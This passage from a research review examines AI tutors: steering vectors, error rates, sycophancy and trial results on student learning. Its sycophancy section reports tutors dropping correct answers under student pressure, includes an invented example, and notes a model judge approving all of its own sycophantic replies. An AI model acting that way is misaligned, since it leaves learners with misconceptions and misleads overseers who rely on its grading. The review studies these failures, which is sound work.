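Other systems plan across more than one problem or solution step. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) uses a small program, trained by reinforcement learning, to choose which concept to teach next, and a language model to conduct the dialogue. With simulated students, this combination did better than leading language models working alone. Those models mostly had the subject knowledge, but had difficulty ordering the topics, holding the conversation and judging progress all at once over a long session. The courses had at most 20 concepts, so a year of algebra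 would be a much harder test. The system in *Planning-Guided Tutoring with Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, writes a step-by-step teaching plan from the solution before the conversation starts, and keeps a memory based on assessments of the learner. *Learning to Prompt* describes a simpler version, in which software picks one of 20 teaching prompts, such as a warm "Coach" or a brisk "Minimal" style.

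### Steering the model from inside

The most direct control so far works on the model's internal calculations. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) sorts a tutor's messages into seven moves. Four come from AutoTutor and range from an open-ended pump, through a hint and a prompt, to an assertion, which tells the student the answer. The other three are feedback ("Not quite"), focusing ("How did you get 2?") and a question about the student's own understanding.

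As a language model generates text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next. *PIVOT* adds a second list, called a steering vector, to push the reply towards a particular move:

h′ = h + γ × v

Here h is the original list, v is the vector for the move, and γ is the strength. To find v for hints, the model generates many replies, and a model judge labels the move in each. Training then adjusts v to make hints more likely and the moves that the model confuses with hints less likely. The model's parameters stay the same, so a teacher can make hints more or less likely, or combine moves, without retraining the model. An earlier study, *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026), used vectors in a similar way to imitate the styles of individual human tutors.

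At a steering strength of 1.5, the replies made the intended move 89% of the time in maths conversations and 81% of the time in university computing conversations that the training had not included. Two human annotators closely agreed with the judge on 160 replies. But only 75% of the maths replies were relevant to the conversation. If wrong moves and irrelevant replies occur independently, about two thirds of the maths replies were relevant and made the intended move. Above a strength of 2, relevance and fluency fell sharply. Similar moves are also hard to separate. Steering towards feedback at a strength of 1 worked 48% of the time, and 73% once the researchers subtracted the vectors for the moves most often confused with feedback.

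Thirty maths teachers then tried the controls as sliders, with a simulated student. Of these, 22 preferred the conversation they had steered, three preferred one without steering, and five had no preference. The comparison favoured the sliders because teachers could adjust and regenerate the steered conversation until they liked it, while the unsteered one wasn't tuned. The study didn't measure learning. This kind of steering requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a school that rents a closed model could use it only if the supplier built it in.

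*PIVOT* makes a model much better at carrying out a move, but someone still has to choose the move, which was also the harder task for BART-base in 2023. The teachers in the *PIVOT* study used focusing most for students who were stuck or off track, and relied more on assertion for passive ones. But their sliders stayed fixed for the whole conversation, so a pupil who began stuck would keep getting help meant for a stuck pupil even after they understood. Fawzi and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work. A graph like StratL's could choose the move on each turn and the vectors could carry it out, if the system labels the pupil's state correctly.

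## Is the tutor right, and can learners tell when it is not?

A tutor can keep to its teaching strategy and still mislead a pupil, because it can be wrong about the subject or about the pupil. Telling a class that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun is a mistake about the subject, and anyone with a textbook can find it. Mistakes about the pupil are harder to find. For example, a pupil might start solving 3x + 5 = 20 by dividing everything by 3, and the tutor might assume that the pupil has forgotten the 5. The tutor's explanation of subtracting 5 may be correct, but it doesn't help the pupil, who had made no mistake.

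### How often tutors get the subject wrong

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded 23 German children aged 9 to 13 as they built programs in Scratch, a visual block language, while talking to Google's Gemini 2.5 and sharing their screens with it. The researchers counted Gemini's central factual errors, such as telling a child to look for the "repeat" block among the blue blocks when it is orange.

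*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* examined feedback on a statistics mock exam from a model that had been given the correct answers, and counted anything that might confuse a student. *EduWild* examined chats between adult learners and 35 chatbots that college teachers had configured, and counted the conversations with at least one piece of incorrect content.

| Study | Subject | Unit counted | Share with an error |
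|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Programming | Replies | 17.0% of 1,170 |
| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* | Statistics | Feedback items | 7.0% of 2,389 |
| *EduWild* | Many, most often writing and language | Whole conversations | 10.1% of 900 |

A tutor's error rate is much higher when counted per conversation than per reply. A typical *EduWild* conversation had seven messages, of which the chatbot probably wrote three or four. If errors were independent, errors in 10.1% of conversations would correspond to errors in only about 3% of replies. Under the same assumption, a tutor that makes an error in 7% of its replies would make at least one in 44% of eight-reply sessions (1 − 0.93⁸ ≈ 0.44). Schools that compare suppliers should check whether each rate is per reply or per session. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a far lower rate,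 with five known errors among 3,617 drafts, but nobody rechecked the drafts that tutors had approved, so some errors may have been missed.

The table cannot be used to rank subjects, because the studies also differ in the model, the learners' ages and the definition of an error. A 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari compared subjects more directly. According to MindShift, the broadcaster KQED's education news site, ChatGPT's error rate was 25% in basic algebra, 47% in intermediate algebra and 29% in statistics. The researchers then had it solve each problem ten times and took the most common answer, which reduced the rates to zero, 2% and 13%. This method removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not those the model makes nearly every time, which would reach the most pupils.

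Those rates are out of date. Most of the *EduWild* chatbots were running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 when the researchers exported the data, and models released since then probably make fewer mistakes about school subjects. These studies also can't show whether a pupil in Estonia gets as many correct replies as one in England. Jacobs and colleagues worked in German, but none of the studies ran the same tutor in two languages.

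### Judging a student's working

A low average error rate can hide serious errors, because most of what students write is correct and conventional. In a hypothetical set of 100 student steps, 80 are correct and standard, 10 are valid but unusual, and 10 are wrong. A tutor that correctly judges 79 of the standard steps and half of each other group is right 89% of the time, but it rejects half of the unusual methods and approves half of the mistakes.

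Language models seem to have trouble judging student work that departs from the best solution. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 10,836 pairs of student solutions and feedback in propositional logic, where a student derives a conclusion by applying fixed rules. The models were almost perfect at recognising the best steps, but they too often rejected valid steps that took a longer route and accepted wrong solutions.

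*TutorGym* (2025) found an earlier version of the problem in four models from 2024. None did better than chance at spotting incorrect steps, and the models that were best at recognising correct steps were the worst at spotting incorrect ones. In ten areas of maths, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 81% of the correct steps but only 25% of the incorrect ones. A tutor with that bias may be pleasant to use, but it gives little help to students who are making mistakes.

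A student can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) study tutors that judge the final answer without checking how the student reached it. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A tutor that praises this answer also approves a method that fails on almost every other fraction.

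In the Scratch study, the tutor missed children's mistakes far more often than it made factual errors. Before the lessons, a researcher tested the tutor in a quiet room with a studio microphone and 24 programs, each containing a typical mistake. The tutor made central factual errors in 15.3% of its replies and, when there was a mistake to discuss, missed it in 15.7%. With children, factual errors rose only slightly, to 17.0%, but the tutor missed the child's mistake in 61.5% of 603 replies. In one exchange, a child answered "yes", and the tutor confirmed that some blocks were nested correctly when the screen showed that they were not.

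Children gave the tutor much less information than the adult did. Half of their messages had six words or fewer, the most common message was "yes", and they often interrupted. Jacobs and colleagues could not tell whether the tutor had misread the screen, misheard the child or failed in some other way. Because they scored every reply, one uncorrected mistake could count several times. The person who did most of the scoring had also taught the classes. Still, the gap between the children's and the adult's results is so large that a supplier should not rely on tests in which articulate adults play the pupils.

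### Working out what a learner knows

A tutor also needs a learner model to choose suitable help. Classic knowledge tracing builds that model from a list of right and wrong answers, but a conversation gives less tidy evidence. A chat may contain only a sentence such as "I took the 5 away but then I got stuck."

Adak and colleagues describe systems in which a language model reads each exchange, names the skills involved and estimates whether the student used them correctly. A tracing method then updates an estimate of how well the student knows each skill, which the tutor can use to choose its next move.

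Each stage can add errors. If the system treats "solving equations" as a single skill, a pupil who can divide but not subtract gets one middling estimate that describes neither ability. The language model may also misread an answer. With the values used earlier for subtracting a number from both sides, one correct answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.78. If the model mislabels one in ten correct answers and one in ten wrong ones, a "correct" label should raise the estimate only to 0.71. A tutor that ignores this will move pupils on too early. The problem is probably worse with young children, who often say they have understood when they have not, according to research cited by Jacobs and colleagues.

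Few studies have tested every step from modelling the learner to measuring an outcome. Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies in October 2026 and found that 20 modelled the learner and 14 used that model to choose the next action. Only nine, or about 10%, did both, had an explicit teaching strategy, and measured an outcome for the learner or the task.

Even those nine studies don't necessarily show that the learner model helped. Studies qualified if they contained all four parts, even if they didn't show that a student's result changed the estimate and the tutor's next move. A better test would keep the conversation fixed, change only the estimate, and see whether the tutor changes its help. Borchers and Shou did something similar with older language models and saw little change. If the help does change, researchers would still need to check that the new help is better for the student.

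### How pressure changes a correct answer

A tutor can also judge a claim correctly and then back down. Sycophancy in tutoring means agreeing with a learner's mistaken claim because the learner presses for agreement. Training that rewards satisfying replies encourages models to give away answers, and probably encourages sycophancy too.

In an invented example, a pupil writes, "I think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun." The tutor replies that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. The pupil answers, "But my notes literally say it's the distance." The tutor then writes, "Good point! For your class, distance is the main reason, so go with your notes." The tutor's first reply was correct, but it abandoned that answer when the pupil objected. A better second reply would be, "It's easy to get that down wrong in a lesson.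 If distance were the reason, what season would Australia have in January?"

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, treat such a retreat as a safety failure. They define educational safety as how well a tutor avoids raising the risk of lasting misconceptions, misplaced confidence or over-reliance. A polite reply that is harmless in the usual sense can still be unsafe by this definition, because learners trust tutors and seldom check what they say.

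EduFrameTrap is a test built from 360 misconceptions in maths, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. In each conversation, a scripted student states a misconception with low, medium or high confidence, and the tutor replies. The student then applies one of three kinds of pressure: bringing up an advanced idea that seems to support the claim, citing their notes, or pleading not to be told they are wrong again. Only the tutor's next reply is scored. The final test used 252 of the misconceptions, which gave 2,268 conversations for each of two models.

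| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced idea | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or other authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

Both models gave in about one time in seven, but to different kinds of pressure, so a single score would make them look the same. The rates also varied by subject, from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. GPT-5.2 gave in to appeals to notes or feelings about equally often whether the student sounded sure or unsure.

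The grading may be the most useful part of the study for schools. The same two models acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 approved all 322 of its own replies that were ultimately classed as sycophantic. A supplier that used GPT-5.2 to grade a GPT-5.2 tutor would have reported a perfect score. The two researchers reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and ruled that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were sycophantic. If that rate held for all such replies, the overall sycophancy rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. However, the researchers were also arguing that sycophancy is a serious problem, so independent graders might have been more lenient.

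Kasneci and Kasneci say that their rates do not estimate how common sycophancy is among tutors in general. They tested two models with artificial conversations and did not measure whether any learner kept a misconception. They also did not test what happens when the student asks again without pressure, so some of the failures may be mistakes the tutor would have made anyway.

They also discuss the objection that giving way can be good teaching. A blunt correction may discourage a nervous pupil, and a tutor often should follow the class teacher's conventions where courses differ, such as on whether zero is a natural number. They answer that a tutor may be warm, cautious or deferential as long as it doesn't endorse or obscure the mistake. That works well for the cause of summer, where the notes are wrong. For matters of convention, the tutor needs to know what the course teaches.

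Learners may not notice when a tutor is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot to fix faulty machine-learning models. With the more sycophantic one, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions and followed bad advice more often. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way for a school to find the problem. The Technical University of Munich's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* advises schools to test tutors for sycophancy before using them in class.

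### What undetected errors cost

In the planted-error experiment by Li and colleagues, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. According to Stevens News, learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also harmed learning and lowered people's confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

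Non-native English speakers and people new to chatbots were less likely to report the errors. Scores fell most among women and people who knew little about the subject beforehand. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that students use such chatbots only after they have been introduced to a concept, for instance to prepare for a test. That would be a serious restriction, because many of the pupils who most need a tutor are beginners.

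*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for 12 maths problems. Three groups got feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth got none. Learners whose feedback was always right improved more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those who got only wrong feedback were more confused and took longer, and the researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result.

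The two experiments are compatible. Learners soon notice when a tutor is always wrong, and once they stop believing it, they have to think for themselves. Feedback that was wrong half the time produced no significant benefit over no feedback. Real tutors are wrong much less often, so a learner can see many good replies before a bad one and will have little reason to suspect it. Prior knowledge helped here too, since learners who knew more were better at recognising the wrong feedback.

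### When trust is warranted

Trust in a tutor is warranted when learners rely on it where it is reliable and check or ignore it where it is not. Trusting it less overall does not achieve this. If a tutor gives 90 right replies and 10 wrong ones, a pupil who believes everything takes in all 10 errors. A suspicious pupil who rejects 30 replies at random takes in seven errors but loses 27 correct explanations, and one in ten of the replies this pupil believes is still wrong. A pupil who knows how to check might reject eight of the wrong replies and five of the right ones, and is the only one of the three who is more likely to believe a right reply than a wrong one.

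Students often judge a tutor by something other than whether it is correct. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a junior-high student stopped reading a solution as soon as it used a method from high school. She needed the explanation to fit what she had learned and could write in an exam. That is sensible, but a method's familiarity doesn't show whether it is correct.

Students may rely on an AI tutor even when they trust it less than a human expert. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students trusted human experts but avoided asking them for fear of judgement. They trusted AI less but relied on it heavily because it was available and anonymous. Only eight students took part, but the finding is plausible. A student who needs help at 11 p.m. and is embarrassed to ask a teacher will probably use a chatbot even if they doubt its accuracy.

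### Testing the remedies

Learners can check a reply against sources, but only if they open them. Learners in the planted-error experiment had a textbook and web search but still missed most of the errors. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) shortened the chatbot's replies. Learners became better at detecting errors that involved faulty logic, but they did not consult other resources more often.

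Sources may help more when the tutor uses them. *EduWild* added six instructions to ten chatbots, one of which told them to base claims on the available evidence and check their reasoning. In a study with 200 college students, the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%. The study tested all six instructions together, so it is unclear how much the one about evidence contributed. The share of conversations in which the chatbot gave answers away too early also rose, from 6.0% to 9.8%. Uploading course materials is evidently not enough, since 32 of the 35 chatbots in the original data already had at least one reference file.

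In the follow-up experiment, a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but it had mixed effects on learning. This is unsurprising, because a constant warning makes learners more suspicious without telling them which replies to doubt. A tutor could instead solve each problem ten times and express doubt only when its answers disagree. This would help learners tell which replies to doubt, though it would still miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

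General warnings are easier to add, and most chatbots already carry one. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a warning with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave hints on pairs of equations. Some students were told that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically, while the others were told only to pay careful attention to its messages. The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken.

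The fox used hand-written hints and never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether the warning helps students catch one. Oddly, students who had just read that the fox might be wrong asked it for more help. Perhaps they wanted a second hint to check the first, or perhaps the warning made them less sure of themselves. Jacobs and colleagues showed children a video explaining that their tutor could be wrong, and 9 of the 23 still trusted that its answers were always correct. Only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense.

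Required checking is more promising in theory, but none of these experiments made learners check a reply before moving on. Li and colleagues paid a small bonus for reported errors, and the low detection rate suggests that encouragement alone won't work. Pupils need a checking method they can carry out. A tutor for equations could require the pupil to put the answer back into the equation before continuing, which would expose a wrong answer from either the tutor or the pupil. In history, the pupil would have to compare the tutor's explanation with a textbook.

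Schools could also teach checking as a skill. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built their own chatbots, and software secretly rewrote some of the replies to be fluent but wrong. The children could not switch this off. The software made errors more likely when a child's instructions to the chatbot were vague, so the exercise mainly teaches chatbot design. A school that planted errors in maths or history would have to correct every one afterwards so that pupils did not learn them as facts.

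Telling pupils that their tutor is a machine is honest, but it may do little to help them catch mistakes. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they believed to be human or AI. Students reported five mistakes by each kind of tutor. They thought less of a tutor that made a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away. One student excused the AI tutor by saying, "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess." Students' reactions did not differ consistently between tutors they believed were human and those they believed were AI.

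How a developer presents an AI tutor may matter more than whether it is always correct. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), students who discussed physics with an AI playing a fellow student improved far more than a control group that discussed the history of physics. The researchers found early signs that the gains did not depend on the AI being correct. People expect a classmate to be wrong sometimes and may argue back. But the control group did not practise the same physics, so the comparison cannot show that an AI classmate works better than an AI teacher.

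None of these studies asked teachers or parents how many errors they would accept. The parents who objected in New York and Los Angeles complained about vetting, consent and privacy, and did not name an acceptable error rate. The clearest evidence of what educators accept comes from the Scratch study, whose researchers found factual errors in 15.3% of the tutor's replies and had to decide whether to continue. They worried that the tutor might confuse or discourage the children, but went ahead with parents' written consent and the school's permission. They limited the tutor to about 45 minutes, with six children at a time and a teacher in the room throughout. Under those conditions, a tutor saves a school very little of the teacher's time.

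## Do students learn more or less?

A tutor can follow its teaching strategy, get the subject right and still teach very little. If a pupil solves nine equations out of ten with a tutor's help, the score reflects the work of both, and it would be the same if the tutor had supplied every hard step. To find out what the pupil learned, somebody has to test the pupil again without the tutor.

Practice scores are most misleading when pupils over-rely on the tutor, meaning that they use it in place of their own thinking or checking, so they perform worse without it. Over-reliance raises their practice scores while reducing how much practice they get.

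### What a good trial measures

A good trial assigns pupils or classes to the tutor at random, so that the groups are alike at the start, and then tests everyone without it. Part of the test should measure transfer, which means solving new problems without help after practising on others. A pupil who practised on 3x + 5 = 20 might have to work out a taxi fare with a fixed charge and a price per mile.

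The trial should also test pupils again some weeks later, because people forget. In a Brazilian experiment, business undergraduates who used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others. The ChatGPT users scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The experiment is one of 52 studies in a review that Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published in November 2026.

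Pupils' opinions are a poor measure of how much they learn. The same review describes an experiment in England in which 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who only used a chatbot, but pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

Researchers usually report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the SD on a test is 15 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 points. The typical effect in education trials is about 0.10 SD, according to a benchmark that Eedi cites.

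### The Turkish high-school trial

The best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had guidance from teachers and gave hints without the answer. A third group had no AI.

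| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

These are relative differences, so a pupil who would otherwise have scored 60 on the exam would score about 50 after using GPT Base. The pupils without AI must have found the practice hard. If grades were out of 100, their average must have been 44 or lower for a 127% gain to be possible.

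Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The GPT Tutor result is just as important for schools. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades, but the researchers claim only that its safeguards largely prevented harm, not that its users learned more than pupils with no AI. A supplier that reported only the practice grades could have presented this result as a great success.

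The trial doesn't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and drew on what teachers knew about the problems. Withholding answers may not always help. In a 2026 experiment that Walker and colleagues review, 199 US college students got feedback from GPT-5 on their work. Those who received the correct answer and an explanation right away did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints.

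One plausible explanation is that an answer helps after a student has tried the problem but does harm when it replaces the attempt. There is still little evidence for this. In another trial in the review, graduate students had to write their own debugging hints before they could see the AI's. Their later test scores were not significantly different from those of students who could see the AI's hints at any time.

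### The Harvard physics trial

A trial at Harvard gave a much more favourable result. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 undergraduates two physics lessons in consecutive weeks. Each student had one lesson in class and the other at home with an AI tutor called PS2 Pal. According to The Hechinger Report, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The median test scores were 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 after the class, so "twice as much" refers to the improvement since a pre-test, not the scores themselves.

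The comparison was demanding because the classes already used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. But PS2 Pal had much more guidance than an ordinary chatbot. Kestin gave it his class activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for them, and it was instructed to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The result therefore applies to planned lessons delivered by a tutor. MindShift also quotes Kestin's caution about the paper's provocative title.

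Students took the test straight after each lesson, so the trial can't show how much they remembered a month later. Two lessons are also too few to show whether students would start to depend on the tutor. The students were Harvard undergraduates, who are used to studying alone, and a 13-year-old who dislikes maths might have given up.

### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 younger pupils, aged 13 or over, from 48 maths classes in 12 ordinary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The other classes continued with standard lessons.

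In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. Teachers wrote the opening prompts. All the teachers had the same day of training, and many taught both kinds of class. Pupils could not switch Guided Learning off, and they seem to have got used to it. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 1% in the last full week. A Gemini model classified the conversations.

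Google hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the maths tests. After adjustment for earlier scores, the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations (SD) ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. This figure covers all pupils in those classes, including the 31% who had less than the intended 12 hours. Google also reports 0.380 SD for pupils who completed the 12 hours. That is roughly 0.258 ÷ 0.69, and it rests on the assumption that pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing.

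Chance could account for much of the effect, since the 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488. The Gemini classes also happened to start about 0.17 SD behind, and without adjusting for earlier scores, their final lead was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting is the right method here, but a result that depends on it needs repeating. Google is running similar trials in other countries.

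Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The estimated effect was about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below. Google suspects that weak reading, among other things, held some pupils back, but initial reading scores made no detectable difference to the gain.

Pupils in grade 8 gained about 0.35 SD, while those in grade 7 did 0.08 SD worse than their comparison classes. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that small loss may well be noise. Still, nearly all of the average benefit across the two grades came from grade 8.

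The comparison classes made almost no measurable progress during the trial (0.007 SD), and Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers. The Gemini classes had devices, pair work, a new lesson structure and on-site technical help as well as a language model. Google says the intervention was not a technological fix and that teachers were essential. To isolate Gemini's contribution, a trial would need a third group with the same lesson structure and pair work but a textbook instead of the chatbot.

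### Turning test scores into years of schooling

Few people know what 0.258 SD means, so Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* told the public that the gains were "equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". The calculation divides the effect by the amount that pupils typically gain in a year:

years = effect ÷ typical gain per year

Google's range implies that pupils typically gain between 0.15 and 0.22 SD per year, a figure Google takes from research on low- and middle-income countries. The effect is divided by this yearly gain to convert it into years of learning, so even a modest effect becomes a large number of years when pupils learn little in an ordinary year.

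Other education researchers use very different rates to convert standard deviations (SD) into months of schooling. In the Taipei Python course, students whose practice problems adapted to them scored 0.15 SD higher than students with a fixed sequence, and the researchers described that difference as six to nine months of schooling. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, that equated 0.11 SD with three months. Eedi counted the 0.30 SD from an earlier two-year trial of its platform as four months. The last column below shows how much schooling each conversion gives for 0.1 SD, with a year counted as 12 months.

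| Study | Effect | Published conversion | Months per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.258 SD | 1.2 to 1.7 years | 5.6 to 7.9 |
| Python course (adaptive against fixed problems) | 0.15 SD | 6 to 9 months | 4 to 6 |
| Goblins | 0.11 SD | 3 months | 2.7 |
| Eedi platform | 0.30 SD | 4 months | 1.3 |

The Sierra Leone gain would be worth about three and a half months of learning at Eedi's conversion rate, and Eedi could have reported a gain of up to two years at Google's. Angel Chung, who led the Python study, acknowledged that her conversion was "not a perfect estimate", according to the Star-Telegram.

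The conversion also hides the uncertainty. Google's method gives about six weeks of learning at one end of the 95% interval and more than three years at the other. The pupils also did not learn a year of maths in eight weeks. Half of the test covered topics taught during the trial, so a pupil could do well on it without getting ahead in the rest of the curriculum. Schools should compare effects in standard deviations and check what the comparison group was doing.

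### When pupils don't use the tutor

The longest trial so far suggests that many pupils will barely talk to a tutor even when their school sets aside time for it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. Their counterparts in the other grades had their usual sessions, often with practice software that had no chatbot.

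Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. That is a useful gain for roughly $15 per pupil per year. But earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor imply a similar gain per hour of practice, so the extra practice could explain the whole effect.

Pupils' messages support that explanation. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat adds that many pupils sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

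In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder prefers to "anchor on" a larger figure, 0.14 SD, the estimate for pupils who took part for a full year. This is a fair estimate for a pupil who stays in the sessions, but a school that assigns a whole grade to them should expect the smaller one. New York's mayor said he had yet to see independent evidence that AI benefits middle-school pupils. The Khan Academy trial is independent and covers the right ages, but the AI may not have contributed to the small gain it found.

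Pupils may need a reason to use the help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nearly 7,000 middle-school pupils in a maths lesson. The study randomly varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Overall, the tutor slowed practice down and did not improve scores on a later test. With the three-in-a-row rule, pupils did better on one kind of question they had practised, but not on the broader test. The rule makes sense because a pupil who can skip a question after getting it wrong can also skip the explanation, but a gain on one kind of question could easily be luck.

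Better-chosen problems may also draw more effort from pupils, as they seem to have done in the Python trial. Chung and colleagues held the final exam in person with no digital devices, so the scores measure what students could do without a chatbot. Students from less elite schools appeared to gain more. But all the students had volunteered for the course, as The Hechinger Report notes, so pupils in a compulsory remedial session may respond differently to well-chosen problems.

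### Why the results differ

The Stanford review's repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026, but only 52 met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect. Of these, 42 examined tools for students, and most of the newer ones involved college students. Five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, while the previous review, in March, had none. A language model did the first round of screening, and many of the papers have not been peer reviewed.

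Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, although neither use improves learning consistently. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports this pattern within one experiment, in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with AI. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI and still had a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them.

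Those students chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been more diligent. A university trial by Gallegos avoids that problem by giving some students guidance on how to learn with a course chatbot. Their exam scores rose by 0.21 SD and their chance of passing by 12 percentage points, and the guidance mattered more than getting students to adopt the chatbot.

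The teacher's role may matter as much as the software. In October 2026, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released two studies whose results seem to conflict. In one, he randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Barshay reports that the assistant undermined students' engagement and hurt their grades. In the other, the Goblins study, middle-school teachers picked the problems and could upload their own. About half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they later scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used the software less or not at all.

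The teachers may not explain these results, because only the Maryland study was a randomised trial. Pupils who kept using Goblins may have been keener on maths. The students also differed in age, and the college courses covered many subjects. The Sierra Leone study is better evidence that a teacher-led design can work, although no group there used Gemini without a teacher's plan.

Trials also differ in what they compare the tutor with. In Sierra Leone, Gemini was compared with lessons in which pupils made almost no progress, while Khanmigo was compared with small remedial groups that often already had good software. A tutor that taught equally well in both settings could therefore look far more effective in Sierra Leone.

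Which pupils gain most may depend on how much the tutor requires them to do. Strong pupils gained most in Sierra Leone, where pairs had to type questions and make sense of the replies, while beginners gained most in Taipei, where software adjusted the difficulty for them. A tutor that relies on pupils to ask good questions will probably suit those who already know what to ask.

### What the Eedi trials can settle

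The 2025 trial of supervised LearnLM tested pupils on the same day, and its researchers called for studies over several months with outside tests. Eedi began one in spring 2026, with 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools. For 12 weeks, each pupil who answered a question wrongly got one of four kinds of help: videos and practice questions, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor with information about the pupil's past work. Eedi promised results for the summer but had not published any by early December.

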